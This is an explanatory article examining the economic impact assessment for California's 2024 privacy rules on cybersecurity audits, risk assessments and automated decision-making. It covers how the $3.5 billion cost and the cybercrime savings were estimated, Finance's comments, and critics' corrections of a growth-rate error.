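# The cost estimates for California's rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

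## The proposed rules and the economic assessment that state law required

The California Privacy Protection Agency (the Agency) writes and enforces rules under California's main consumer privacy law. In August 2024 it sent the state's Department of Finance (Finance) an economic study of a new package of rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and software that makes decisions about people. The study estimated that the rules would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and forecast much larger savings later. Each side in the dispute over the rules used those figures. The cost estimate fell when the Agency narrowed the package in 2025.

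The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) took effect in 2020 and gave Californians the right to know what personal information a business has collected about them, to have it deleted and to stop the business selling it. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and added further rights, such as the right to correct information and to limit what a business does with sensitive information. The power to write rules passed from the state Attorney General to the Agency in 2022, and the Agency's first set took effect in March 2023. According to the Agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the statute also required it to write the rules in the second set, which cover cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The Agency had a say in how many businesses to include and how much to require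 of them, and the cost depended heavily on both.

### What the draft required in August 2024

The Agency's board considered the draft text and preliminary cost estimates on July 16, 2024. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it declined to start the formal process that day, partly because members disagreed about the rules' scope. The economic study went ahead anyway. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) described a five-part package in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*.

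All five parts started from the businesses that the CCPA already covers. A business is covered if its revenue in the previous year was above about $28 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or if it gets at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The first part added several small duties to existing CCPA rules. For example, a business that refused a request to delete or correct information would have to tell the person that they could complain to the Agency and the Attorney General. The second part specified when insurance companies must comply with the CCPA, since the state's Insurance Code also governs them. The other three parts were new, and a hypothetical online retailer can illustrate all of them. It has $40 million in revenue, records on 300,000 Californians, and software that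 scores job applicants for a manager who relies heavily on the score.

A cybersecurity audit is an independent check of how a business protects personal information. The draft required one from any business that made half or more of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also required one from any business with revenue above $28 million that handled the personal information of 250,000 or more consumers or households, or the sensitive personal information of 50,000 or more consumers. The retailer would need an audit because of its revenue and the number of customers whose records it holds. It would have to choose a qualified auditor and provide any information the auditor requested. The auditor could be an employee who reported to the board or to an executive with no direct responsibility for cybersecurity. After testing systems and interviewing staff, the auditor would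 describe any weaknesses in a report. The retailer would then present the results to its most senior security staff and send the Agency a certificate of completion. Businesses would have 24 months from the rules' effective date to finish the first audit, and would have to complete another every year after that. A company that had already done an audit for another purpose could reuse it and add anything missing.

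A risk assessment is a business's written weighing of the privacy risks and benefits of a use of personal information. Any business under the CCPA would have to write one before it did any of the following:

- sold or shared personal information;
- processed sensitive personal information;
- used automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a "significant decision" or for "extensive profiling";
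- used personal information to train certain kinds of ADMT or artificial intelligence.

A significant decision is one with important consequences for a person, such as whether they get a loan, a home, a job or medical care. Extensive profiling includes analyzing people at work, at school or in public places, and profiling them to target advertisements. The triggers are so broad that Behnke and colleagues expected nearly every business subject to the CCPA to meet at least one.

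Our retailer would need a risk assessment for its hiring software. It would have to write down why it scores applicants this way, what information the software uses, what harm could follow, such as discrimination, and what protections it has. It could not score applicants this way if the risks to their privacy outweighed the benefits. It would have to review the assessment at least every three years and send the Agency a short version. If the Agency or the Attorney General asked for the full version, the retailer would have to provide it within 10 business days.

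The rules on ADMT itself turned on a definition. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), ADMT covers any technology that runs computations on people's personal information in order to make a decision itself, to stand in for a human decision-maker or to "substantially facilitate" a human's decision. The last phrase brings in the retailer, whose manager makes the final choice. Under the draft, software substantially facilitates a decision when its output is a "key factor" in what the human decides, and LexBlog's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November* (2024) notes that the draft's own example was a score. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims gave a humbler case: a spreadsheet formula that a business uses to decide which employees to lay off. (In 2025 the Agency narrowed the definition to technology that replaces or substantially replaces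 human decision-making.)

A business would have to follow the ADMT rules if it used the technology for a significant decision or extensive profiling, or used personal information to train ADMT for certain purposes. The retailer would have to give applicants a notice beforehand explaining why it uses the software, how the software works and what their rights are, and let them opt out. Applicants who did not opt out could find out what the software's output was and how the retailer used it. The retailer could refuse an opt-out if applicants could appeal to a qualified human, or if it had checked that the software worked as intended and did not discriminate, and had safeguards to keep it that way. Neither exception would apply to profiling for behavioral advertising or to training ADMT.

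### The duty to assess the cost

According to the California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations* page, Senate Bill 617 of 2011 requires a state agency to prepare a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment (here, an impact assessment) for any rule whose economic impact it estimates at more than $50 million. Finance's regulations, which appear in full in the California Department of General Services' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for Major Regulations* (2014), apply that threshold to any 12-month period up to a year after the rule is fully in force. Agencies cannot subtract savings from costs when measuring a rule against the threshold, so one that costs businesses $60 million and saves them $60 million still counts as major. Behnke and colleagues preliminarily estimated the privacy package's combined costs and benefits at more than $4 billion in the first year, over 80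 times the threshold.

The legal database Counsel Stack carries the text of the governing statute, section 11346.3 of the Government Code, with its list of what an impact assessment must address:

- the creation or loss of jobs in the state;
- the creation or loss of businesses;
- competitive advantages or disadvantages for businesses in California;
- investment in the state;
- incentives for innovation;
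- the benefits of the rule, including those to health, safety and quality of life.

Under Finance's regulations, an agency should also, where possible, compare its rule with at least one option that would achieve more and one that would achieve less, and it must give its reasons for rejecting each alternative it considered. It must also use a method that can follow effects from industry to industry over several years. The assessment therefore includes forecasts of statewide employment and of gross state product, the value of everything produced in California in a year.

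Outside economists wrote the assessment. Five were from Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy with its own model of the California economy, and two were from California State University, Sacramento. They began detailed work in August 2023. They thanked Finance's chief economist and her staff in their acknowledgments for comments on the work in progress, so Finance had seen some of it before the formal review began. Finance's regulations define economic impact as the effect on businesses and individuals "located in or doing business in California". The economists read the task more narrowly and left out firms with no physical presence in the state, which they considered outside the scope of an impact assessment.

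The Department of Finance advises on an agency's impact assessment but does not approve it, and does not have to certify that its figures are correct. The statute gives the department 30 days to comment on how far the assessment follows the department's regulations. The agency may then update the assessment, and must publish a summary of the comments with its responses. If the agency has broken the regulations, the department's remedy is to point that out in its comments. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews finished rules, provides a firmer check, although it does not have to certify the figures either. According to the text of the code at FindLaw, the office must send a rule back if the agency failed to complete the required assessment, but it may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's on the substance.

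The Agency's director signed the summary form for the assessment on August 21, 2024, and Finance's chief economist, Somjita Mitra, replied by letter on September 20. The California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the method, with some exceptions. It also said that the assessment, a summary of Finance's comments and any responses must go into the rulemaking file, where the public can read and comment on them. If the Agency later made significant changes to the rules, with economic effects that the assessment had not discussed, it would have to report the revised effects on Form 399, the state's standard form for a rule's economic and fiscal effects. The Agency printed Finance's comments and its own replies in the formal notice of November 22, 2024.

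The Department of Finance signed the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the Form 399 for the final rules, in September 2025. The form requires Finance's approval only when an agency has to complete the section on costs to government. The Agency put those costs at $44,625 for new web forms and $129,035 a year for handling complaints and filings. Finance's signature does not mean it endorsed the Agency's estimates for businesses.

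### Baseline and regulatory delta

Section 11346.3 also limits the purpose of an impact assessment, which should inform people about the consequences of regulatory choices and "not reassess statutory policy." California had already settled whether to have a privacy law with a right to delete one's data, so the economists had to work out what the new rules would add to existing law and estimate the cost of those additions.

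They did this with two concepts, the baseline and the regulatory delta. The baseline is what would happen without the new rules, assuming that California's economy grows as the Department of Finance forecasts and every business complies fully with existing law. The regulatory delta is the part of a requirement that goes beyond existing law, and Behnke and colleagues estimated the cost of only this part. They assigned the insurance rules zero cost because, in their view, those rules only specified where existing duties apply and so had no delta.

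A small item among the updates shows how the method works. Existing rules already required a business with a mobile app to provide a link to its privacy policy on the app's platform page or download page. The draft required a link inside the app as well. Writing the policy and creating the link were therefore part of the baseline, and the delta was the time a developer needs to paste an existing link into an app. The economists allowed half an hour at $91.14 an hour, or $45.57. They started from their estimate of 52,326 businesses under the CCPA, took 43% of those as having an app, and assumed that 65% of the apps lacked the link. (The old rules had suggested an in-app link without requiring it, so some businesses had one already.) The sum is

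52,326 × 0.43 × 0.65 × $45.57 = $666,467,

or about 14,600 businesses paying for half an hour of work each.

The $45.57 estimate assumes that a business already complied fully with the old rule. A business that was behind on compliance could spend more, and one that had ignored the old rule and had no privacy policy to link to would spend much more. The economists deliberately left out this extra cost because the old rule had already imposed it, which is a fair way to judge what the Agency was adding.

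The definitions of the baseline also differ. Section 11346.3 defines it as the most cost-effective set of measures that would achieve the rule's purpose equally well, while Finance's regulations define it as how businesses and individuals would behave without the rule. The economists followed Finance's approach, which gives the whole cost of the rules, including whatever part was unavoidable once the statute obliged the Agency to write rules on these subjects. Using the baseline in section 11346.3 would instead show how much of the cost the Agency could have avoided.

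No CCPA regulations covered cybersecurity audits, risk assessments or ADMT before this package, so the economists counted most of the new requirements in these areas as regulatory delta. They reduced the amount where other laws already required similar work. These three parts account for most of the $3.5 billion.

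## August 2024: how the first-year cost of $3.5 billion was calculated

Behnke and colleagues built nearly every cost in the same way. They estimated how many businesses a requirement would cover, how many hours each would spend on it and what an hour would cost, then multiplied the three. Four parts of the package had a cost:

| Part of the package | Businesses counted | First-year cost | Share of total |
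|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $2.05 billion | 59% |
| ADMT rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | $835 million | 24% |
| Updates to existing CCPA rules | up to 52,326 | $369 million | 11% |
| Risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | $207 million | 6% |
| Total | | $3.46 billion | 100% |

Cybersecurity audits account for nearly 60% of the $3.5 billion first-year cost, and the rules on automated decisions account for less than a quarter.

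### Counting the businesses

No database lists the businesses that the CCPA covers, so the economists had to estimate the number. They began with revenue, which private companies rarely publish. But the state publishes payrolls by industry and size of firm, and federal accounts show the share of each industry's output that goes to pay workers. Dividing payroll by that share gives a rough figure for revenue. If workers receive 40% of an industry's output, a firm with a payroll of $12 million would have revenue of about $30 million. Using this method, the economists estimated that 24,667 California firms were above the $28 million threshold.

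Nobody knew how many smaller firms met the CCPA's other main test, buying, selling or sharing the data of 100,000 consumers or households a year. The economists picked out industries in retail, information and professional services where a firm could plausibly handle that much data, and counted every California firm in them with fewer than 100 employees. There were 27,659. They assumed that this number already included the 500 data brokers on the Agency's register, which stood in for firms that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The total was

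24,667 + 27,659 = 52,326.

The economists warned that counting every small firm in the chosen industries was likely to "substantially overstate" coverage, since a shop with two employees is unlikely to handle 100,000 people's data. If no firm with fewer than five employees handled that much data, the number of small firms counted would fall from about 27,000 to 5,541, and the total to about 31,000. They kept the higher number as an upper bound.

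Removing those firms cuts the number of businesses by about 40% but the first-year cost by only about a sixth, or roughly $580 million, because the economists had not counted them as needing audits.

A different assumption matters more for the audits. A firm with revenue above $28 million needed an audit only if it also handled enough people's personal information. The economists assumed, partly from conversations with people in the industry, that all 24,667 firms above the revenue threshold did, and added the 500 data brokers to reach 25,167. That total looks too high as well. A parts manufacturer with $40 million in revenue and 200 corporate customers would be counted, though it may hold little personal information beyond its staff records. If only half of the 24,667 firms met the data threshold, the audit cost would fall by about $1 billion.

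### The cost of the audits

The economists divided the 25,167 firms into three revenue bands. They assumed that firms in the lowest band would use their own staff, firms in the middle band would hire a small specialist auditor, and firms in the highest band would hire one of the most established auditors.

| Annual revenue | Firms | Hours × hourly rate | Cost per audit | Share with a framework | Their cost per audit | Total |
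|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 18,409 | 750 × $75 | $56,250 | 10% | $39,375 | $1,004 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 6,195 | 1,000 × $150 | $150,000 | 20% | $105,000 | $873 million |
| Over $1 billion | 563 | 1,250 × $290 | $362,500 | 50% | $253,750 | $173 million |

The "framework" in the table is a published security standard, such as ISO 27001 or the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Firms that already check themselves against one have done part of the work, so the economists took 30% off their costs. In the lowest band, for example, 16,568 firms pay the full price and 1,841 pay the reduced one:

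(16,568 × $56,250) + (1,841 × $39,375) = $1,004 million.

The three bands total $2.05 billion. Almost half of this falls on firms with revenue under $100 million, because there are so many of them.

The hours, the hourly rates and the shares of firms with a framework all came from conversations with industry experts. The economists assumed the 30% discount themselves and also tried 10% and 50%. The size of the discount has little effect because few firms get it. The total audit cost is $2.13 billion with a 10% discount and $1.97 billion with a 50% one. The hours matter much more, because if the experts' estimates of them were 20% too high or too low, the audit cost would be off by about $400 million, more than the entire cost of the updates to existing rules.

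### Risk assessments, ADMT and the updates

The economists allowed 120 hours for a risk assessment, a figure from industry sources. They priced each hour at $56.40, the average of the state's wage figures for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. That comes to $6,768 per business.

A full risk assessment usually takes several people months to complete, but the economists counted only the cost of work that existing law doesn't already require. They reasoned that laws against unfair business practices already oblige a company to weigh the harm it does to consumers against the benefits, so the new rules add only the work of organizing and recording what the company already knows. They also included the cost of only one assessment per business, though they acknowledged that some businesses would need several.

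They did not know how many businesses would need a risk assessment, so they tried three possibilities:

- 25% of covered businesses, at a cost of $89 million;
- 50%, at $177 million;
- 100%, at $354 million.

The August 2024 estimate used the average cost for risk assessments, $207 million, which amounts to assuming that 58% of covered businesses would need one. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis, in which nearly every covered business was expected to need one and the Agency's workload was based on all 52,326 filing one. Assuming 100% here too would add nearly $150 million.

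The ADMT estimate has the weakest basis of the four. Drawing on what the experts had told them about audits and risk assessments, the economists judged that a business would need about a quarter of a year to comply, with a software developer spending four to six hours a day on the work for 60 working days. That is 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They had no data on how many businesses used ADMT in the ways the draft covered, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% again. With 300 hours per business, the results were $358 million, $715 million and $1.43 billion, which average $835 million. The full range runs from about $290 million, with the fewest hours and lowest coverage, to $1.7 billion, with the most hours and full coverage.

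The updates to existing rules would require businesses to do several small programming jobs. The two most expensive are building a way for people to confirm that a business holds the right sensitive information about them ($133 million) and a way to trace where disputed information came from ($127 million). Both estimates assume 40 hours of a developer's time at each of the 65% of businesses that did not already have such a system. A tag to mark information whose accuracy a person contests would add $50 million. The economists took the wages from official statistics and estimated the hours themselves.

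If the hypothetical online retailer used no security framework, it would pay $56,250 for its audit, $6,768 for a risk assessment and about $27,300 for the ADMT rules. Adding the updates, which cost an average of about $7,000 per business, brings its first-year total to roughly $97,000.

### Later years and small businesses

The economists expected costs to drop sharply after the first year. They assumed that audits, risk assessments and ADMT would each cost 30% of their first-year figure annually, falling gradually to 15%, and that the updates would cost nothing after the first year. Annual costs would therefore fall from $615 million to $308 million for audits, from $250 million to $125 million for ADMT, and from $62 million to $31 million for risk assessments.

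They reasoned that a business could reuse its systems after setting them up once, and that new firms would start selling help with compliance. They also pointed to other security frameworks, where renewing an audit costs less than the first one. Still, the reduction is steep. It implies that a firm in the lowest revenue band, which needed 750 hours for its first audit, could do each later one in 113 to 225 hours, although the draft required a complete audit every year.

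The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, the form sent to the Department of Finance with the assessment, lists costs of $3.5 billion in 2027, $900 million in both 2028 and 2029, and $800 million in 2030. It also mistakenly lists "average annual ongoing costs of $1.0 billion", which is the ten-year average including the first year. Under the economists' method, costs after the first year never exceed about $930 million.

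The timing is also doubtful, because the economists placed the entire cost in 2027. According to the form, the rules would take effect that year but the first audits would not be required until 2029, so businesses could have spread the cost. The final rules spread it further. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the audit requirement phases in between January 2027 and April 2030.

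State law defines a small business as one that is independently owned, does not dominate its field, and has fewer than 100 employees and less than $15 million in revenue. The economists could not check ownership or dominance, and had no revenue figures for individual small firms. They therefore counted every covered firm with fewer than 100 employees and revenue below the $28 million threshold as small, and noted that this probably included too many. About 27,700 of the 52,326 businesses are small by this method, and their combined first-year cost under the formulas above is roughly $770 million. Nearly all of them would not need an audit. A small business that had to meet every other requirement would pay about $41,000.

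The overcount affects these figures most. If firms with fewer than five employees were excluded, the combined cost to small businesses would be about $190 million.

### The objections from Capitol Matrix Consulting

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked Capitol Matrix Consulting to review the assessment. In their November 1, 2024 memo, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams argued that the assessment seriously understated the costs and overstated the savings. They gave four main reasons for thinking the cost estimate was too low and put a figure on two of them.

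The best-supported criticism concerns the cost of employees' time. The economists counted only wages, leaving out health insurance, pensions, payroll taxes and overtime. Genest and Williams estimated that these add at least 30% to the hourly cost of an employee, and that a 30% increase would raise the total by over $1 billion.

Genest and Williams were right about the omission. The economists included such costs for the Agency's own staff, multiplying salaries by 1.75 to cover benefits, equipment and other expenses. But the $1 billion also includes a 30% increase in outside auditors' fees, which already allow for overhead and profit. Genest and Williams thought those fees looked low given recent increases in accounting rates, but offered no figures. Applying the 30% increase only to the work priced at employees' wages would add about $720 million.

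They also objected to the exclusion of out-of-state companies that sell to Californians. They wrote that including these companies would add "potentially several billions of dollars" in the first year. Finance's broader definition of economic impact supports the objection. The amount is less certain, because the memo gives the number of these companies only as tens of thousands. At the assessment's average of about $66,000 per business, about 45,000 of them would add $3 billion.

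Genest and Williams argued that these costs matter to California even when companies elsewhere bear them, because some companies might stop selling in California, leaving consumers with less choice and higher prices. They called the count of 52,326 too low but did not mention the economists' warning that it was probably too high for firms inside the state.

The third objection was that the ADMT estimate covered only programming. Businesses would also have to handle opt-outs, answer people who asked how the software was used to judge them, and have staff make the decisions that were no longer automated. Genest and Williams expected this work to cost much more than the programming, though they did not estimate how much.

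The assessment includes $125 million to $250 million a year for automated decision-making technology after the first year. The economists calculated this as a percentage of the programming cost. They didn't estimate how many people would opt out or appeal, although the true cost depends on that number. Their figure works out to 45 to 90 hours a year for each affected business. Even with 90 hours, a lender that received 1,000 requests would have about five minutes for each, which is far too little to reconsider a loan.

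The California Privacy Protection Agency published its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) three weeks after the memo. It explained the draft and didn't reply to the memo, but some of it bears on this cost. The Agency noted that businesses could extend the opt-out systems they already had for other CCPA rights. It had also written exceptions for cases where opting out might be impractical, such as hiring someone for work the same day. These exceptions would reduce the number of opt-outs, but a business that avoided opt-outs by offering appeals to a human would still have to pay that person.

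The California Privacy Protection Agency later removed some of the duties behind the estimates. In 2025 it deleted the requirement to tag contested information. *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers comments on the revised draft, explains that the duties for automated decisionmaking technology now applied only to significant decisions made without human involvement. As a result, another of the memo's points no longer applied, that letting people opt out of a company's own targeted advertising would cut publishers' income and make it harder for small businesses to find customers.

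The last objection was about lost productivity and innovation. The economists had assigned no cost to projects that a business would have to abandon because the privacy risks outweighed the benefits, reasoning that existing law already prohibited them. Genest and Williams replied that the rule could block medical research, where the benefits are uncertain but the risk of a data breach is easier to quantify. They also said that the assessment did not address incentives for innovation, which state law requires it to do. The economists did include a short paragraph predicting that firms would invest in new products to make up for lost business, but they gave no figures.

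To show what might be at stake, the memo cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise global output by 7%. A 7% gain in California would be worth $400 billion a year by 2036, and the memo argues that losing even a small fraction of it would cost tens of billions. This is not an estimate of what the rules would cost. The forecast covers generative AI in general, much of which has nothing to do with deciding who gets a job or a loan. The result also depends entirely on the fraction lost. Losing 5% of the gain would cost $20 billion a year and losing 0.1% would cost $400 million, and the memo gives no reason to prefer either figure.

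## August to November 2024: the projected savings and the objections to them

Behnke and colleagues compared these costs with the only benefit they could quantify, a fall in cybercrime. They expected it to save $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036, when the rules would cost less than $500 million a year. The 2036 figure is about eleven times what their own assumptions support, because they miscalculated how fast cybercrime was growing.

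### The savings formula

The economists used the losses from internet crime that victims in California reported to the FBI's complaint center from 2016 to 2023. They selected seven crimes that they expected audits and risk assessments to reduce: email fraud against businesses, corporate data breaches, identity theft, SIM swapping (hijacking someone's phone number), ransomware, botnets and other malware. They calculated how fast the losses from each had grown, adjusted for inflation, and projected them to 2036.

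They then multiplied the total by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of the victims of one ransomware gang, Hive, reported the crime. Finally, they assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses:

- 2027: $2.4 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $1.5 billion
- 2036: $105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $66.3 billion

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment* (2024), a preliminary summary for the July board meeting, assumed a 10% reduction in losses, worth about $2 billion in the first year. By August the percentage had risen but the saving had fallen, so the estimate of total losses must have dropped from about $20 billion to $12 billion in five weeks. The Agency called the July figure conservative, and the economists also called their August figure conservative.

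The formula also counts every loss reported to the FBI as a loss to a business covered by the CCPA. The economists stated this assumption, but individuals and smaller businesses also report losses to the FBI, and the rules would do less for them.

The economists estimated that audits alone would save $734 million in 2027. Adding risk assessments doubled that estimate, because it raised the number of businesses from 25,167 to 52,326. The savings estimate therefore assumes that every covered business does a risk assessment, while the cost estimate assumes that 58% do.

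None of the projected savings come from the ADMT rules. The economists had no data for estimating the dollar value of those rules or of the updates to existing rules, so they described the benefits in words. People would learn how software had contributed to decisions about them, and could often opt out. Businesses that tested their software for bias would discriminate less in hiring, lending and housing, and the economists linked this reduction in discrimination to higher productivity, lower staff turnover and better health. They also expected less advertising for low-quality sellers and less pricing based on individual profiles.

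The totals therefore include a first-year cost of $835 million for the ADMT rules but no savings from them, so comparing total costs with total savings can't show whether those rules are worth having.

### From $3.5 billion in costs to 98,000 lost jobs

The economists entered the costs and savings into their consultancy's model of the California economy. It is a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which prices and quantities adjust until supply matches demand across the economy. They used it to compare the economy with and without the rules for each year from 2027 to 2036.

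In the model, businesses spend $3.5 billion on compliance in 2027, which reduces their profits and total saving in the state. Investment must equal saving in the model, so it falls by $31 billion. Lower investment then reduces total output by $50 billion, gross state product by $27 billion and employment by the equivalent of 98,000 full-time jobs.

After that the costs are low and the savings from reduced cybercrime keep growing. The economists spread these savings across all industries in proportion to the value each one adds. The same mechanism then works in reverse, with more income leading to more saving and investment. Employment is still 126,000 below the baseline in 2030, but by 2036 it is 241,000 above it, investment is up by $257 billion and gross state product is up by $280 billion.

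These effects are very large relative to their causes. Each dollar of compliance cost reduces investment by about nine dollars in 2027. The economists explained that investment responds to the change in profit, which at first is much bigger than the change in revenue. That explains why investment would fall, but hardly why it would fall by nine times the cost. The job figures also look odd, because gross state product falls by about $275,000 for each job lost in 2027 but rises by nearly $1.2 million for each job gained in 2036.

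### Finance's letter and the Agency's replies

The exceptions that the California Department of Finance (2024) listed in its September letter all concerned the model's results.

Two of the Department of Finance's objections were about tax revenue. The economists had forecast that state revenue would change by between -$3 billion (-0.13%) and +$6 billion (0.3%). Those percentages imply that California collects about $2 trillion a year. Finance pointed out that $6 billion is 2% to 3% of the state's revenue. It also asked why the forecast effect on gross state product was about 10 times the effect on revenue until 2031 and 46 times by 2036, although gross state product had averaged 16 times revenue in recent years. The California Privacy Protection Agency traced both problems to a table that used the wrong revenue data, and said the corrected figures matched Finance's.

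Finance also asked why the projected fall in investment and the later rise were both so large. The economists had called the 2027 fall "small", although it was 5.5% of all investment in the state. They then projected that investment would rise by nearly 36% by 2036, even in industries that the rules didn't directly affect.

The Agency answered that avoided losses would average $18.6 billion a year and that "we optimistically assume the savings are reinvested in California." This explained how the model turned savings into investment, but not why the savings were so large. More than a third of the ten-year total came from 2036, the last year of a cybercrime forecast that Finance had not questioned.

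Finally, Finance asked for job effects by industry. It expected the rules to fall hardest on well-paid workers in information and professional services, which account for about 10% of employment in the state. The Agency replied that only the direct costs would fall mainly on those industries, and that its assumptions about who would benefit were too general for it to say much about particular occupations.

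The October 2024 version of the assessment included the corrected revenue table, the explanation of investment, a revised table of effects by industry, and minor changes to the passage on jobs. The forecasts for 2036 changed slightly, to 233,000 extra jobs and $261 billion of extra investment. The projected cybercrime savings stayed at $66.3 billion.

### The growth-rate error

In their November memo, six weeks after Finance's letter, Genest and Williams pointed out the mistake in the economists' growth calculations. For example, reported losses from email fraud in California rose 358% from 2016 to 2023. The economists divided 358% by eight, the number of years in their data, and got 44.77% a year. They then compounded that rate, so each year's growth applied to all the growth before it.

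A simple average can't be used that way. Seven years of compound growth at 44.77%, starting in 2016, would have multiplied losses by 13 by 2023, when they had really grown 4.58 times. The right rate is the one that reaches 4.58 after seven years:

4.58^(1/7) = 1.2429, or 24.29% a year.

(Eight years of data contain only seven years of growth. The economists got this wrong too, which offset a little of the main error.)

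Correcting the rate for corporate data breaches lowers it from 66.11% to 30.04%. The difference compounds over a long forecast. By 2036, losses from email fraud would be more than 120 times their 2023 level at the economists' rate and 17 times at the correct one.

Using the corrected rates, Genest and Williams estimated that reported losses from the seven crimes would be $9.2 billion in 2036, instead of $105.2 billion. The higher figure was also implausible given past losses. Californians reported losing $2.2 billion to all internet crime in 2023, and the whole country reported losing $37.4 billion over five years. The economists multiplied reported losses by five, so their forecast implied that the seven crimes would cost California over $500 billion in 2036. Genest and Williams noted that this is roughly the current output of the state's business and professional services sector. They doubted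 that businesses would let losses grow that large without spending more on security, regardless of the rules.

They also objected that the data began in 2016, before the European Union's main privacy law and the CCPA took effect, so the trend partly reflects a period of weaker rules. This objection to the baseline is fair, but they did not show that losses grew more slowly after those laws took effect.

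Their own corrected saving contains a discrepancy. They gave it as $6.7 billion for 2036 and said that they had kept the factor of five and the 12.6%. But

$9.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $5.8 billion.

A saving of $6.7 billion would require about $10.6 billion in reported losses. Genest and Williams did not show their calculations, so the source of the difference is unclear. The difference matters little here because both figures are about a tenth of the original or less.

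Three weeks after the memo, the California Privacy Protection Agency still projected savings of $66.3 billion in its formal notice. The forecast gains in jobs, investment and gross state product by 2036 depend on those savings, so they are also far too high.

### Whether the savings still exceed the costs

Even $5.8 billion is much more than the $464 million that the rules would cost in 2036. The earlier years are less clear. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) lists savings for each year to 2030. Email fraud and data breaches make up nearly all of the projected losses, so these totals show roughly how much of each the economists started with. Applying the corrected growth rates gives the following approximate results, in billions of dollars:

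| Year | Cost | Savings as published | Savings with corrected growth | Corrected, without the factor of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2036 | 0.5 | 66.3 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Ten-year total | 9.7 | 186 | 26 | 5 |

With the factor of five, the savings still exceed the costs in every year after the first, though only barely in 2028, and they make up for the expensive first year by 2032. Without the factor, yearly savings don't exceed yearly costs until about 2034, and total savings over the ten years cover only about half of the cost.

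The factor of five is poorly supported. Genest and Williams pointed out that ransomware accounted for only about 1% of the losses in 2023, and that its victims may be unusually reluctant to report, since the FBI discourages paying ransoms. The 20% is also the share of victims who report, while the formula needs the share of losses reported, by value. If people mostly fail to report small losses, multiplying the reported losses by five overstates the total. But some losses do go unreported, so leaving out the factor would understate it. Over ten years, the savings would equal the costs if the factor were about 1.9, which means victims reporting roughly half of their losses by value.

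All of these estimates depend on losses growing by about 25% a year after inflation. If losses stopped growing after 2027, the savings over ten years would total about $8 billion even with the factor of five, which is less than the cost.

### The evidence for a 12.6% reduction

The 12.6% comes from IBM's 2023 survey of the cost of data breaches worldwide. According to Behnke and colleagues, organizations with a high level of noncompliance with existing security laws paid an average of $5.05 million per breach, $560,000 more than the overall average. The economists used this difference as a proxy for what the new rules would save.

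IBM's percentage is a poor proxy for the effect of audits. IBM compared the cost of breaches that had already happened, so the figure does not measure whether audits prevent them. IBM also did not follow any organization before and after an audit. Organizations that ignore security law probably differ from others in many ways, and an audit may not fix the differences that make a breach expensive. The economists applied the percentage to email fraud and SIM swapping as well, which are different crimes from data breaches.

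Genest and Williams added that passing more rules does not make anyone comply with the existing ones. The economists' baseline strengthens this objection because it assumes full compliance, yet they estimated the savings from the extra losses of businesses that don't comply. Under that assumption, California would have no such businesses to improve.

The economists thought the true reduction was likely to be higher than 12.6%, because California has the most cybercrime of any state and the United States has the most expensive breaches of any country. Those facts suggest that there is more money to save, but not that an audit would prevent a larger share of the losses.

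The assessment also cites two academic studies of audits. Steinbart and colleagues (2018) studied the relationship between a company's internal auditors and its information security staff. Companies where the two groups had a good relationship reported more weaknesses in their controls and detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents caused serious harm. The economists argued that finding problems earlier would reduce losses, which is plausible, but the study did not measure losses. Genest and Williams noted that the study also had no data on the quality of the audits, such as the auditors' independence or skills.

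Slapnicar and colleagues (2022) built an index of how effective a company's cybersecurity audits are. The economists cited the study's finding that companies with higher scores managed cyber risk more maturely. Genest and Williams reported that the same study found no evidence that companies with strong audits suffered fewer successful attacks. They concluded that both studies "contradict" the assessment. This goes too far, since failing to find an effect is weaker than showing that there is none, and Steinbart and colleagues measured something else. But neither study supports 12.6% or any other percentage.

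The exact percentage matters less if the factor of five is right. With corrected growth rates, the rules would then have to prevent only about 5% of losses to cover their ten-year cost, compared with about 24% without that factor.

The economists' best evidence that audits work came from interviews with people who carry them out. One said that senior managers rarely pay for repairs until they see a bad report, and that "a finding from internal audit will often drive considerable investment." This plausibly explains how an audit could reduce crime. It also means the cost estimate is incomplete, because it covers the hours spent on the audit but not the investment that follows.

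Genest and Williams raised a similar objection about risk assessments. The economists had costed the assessments as paperwork added to existing duties, but their savings estimate assumed that this paperwork would lead businesses to protect data better. Writing down a risk may well prompt a company to address it, even if the law already required it to. But the company then also has to pay for new safeguards or give up some uses of data, and the economists included neither cost. Leaving out the savings from risk assessments would treat costs and savings consistently, and would cut the 2027 saving roughly in half even before any correction to the growth rates.

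## November 2024 to 2026: how the figures were used, and how they fell

The Agency's board voted 4 to 1 on November 8, 2024, to start formal rulemaking. Staff presented the impact assessment for the first time at that meeting, according to Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024).

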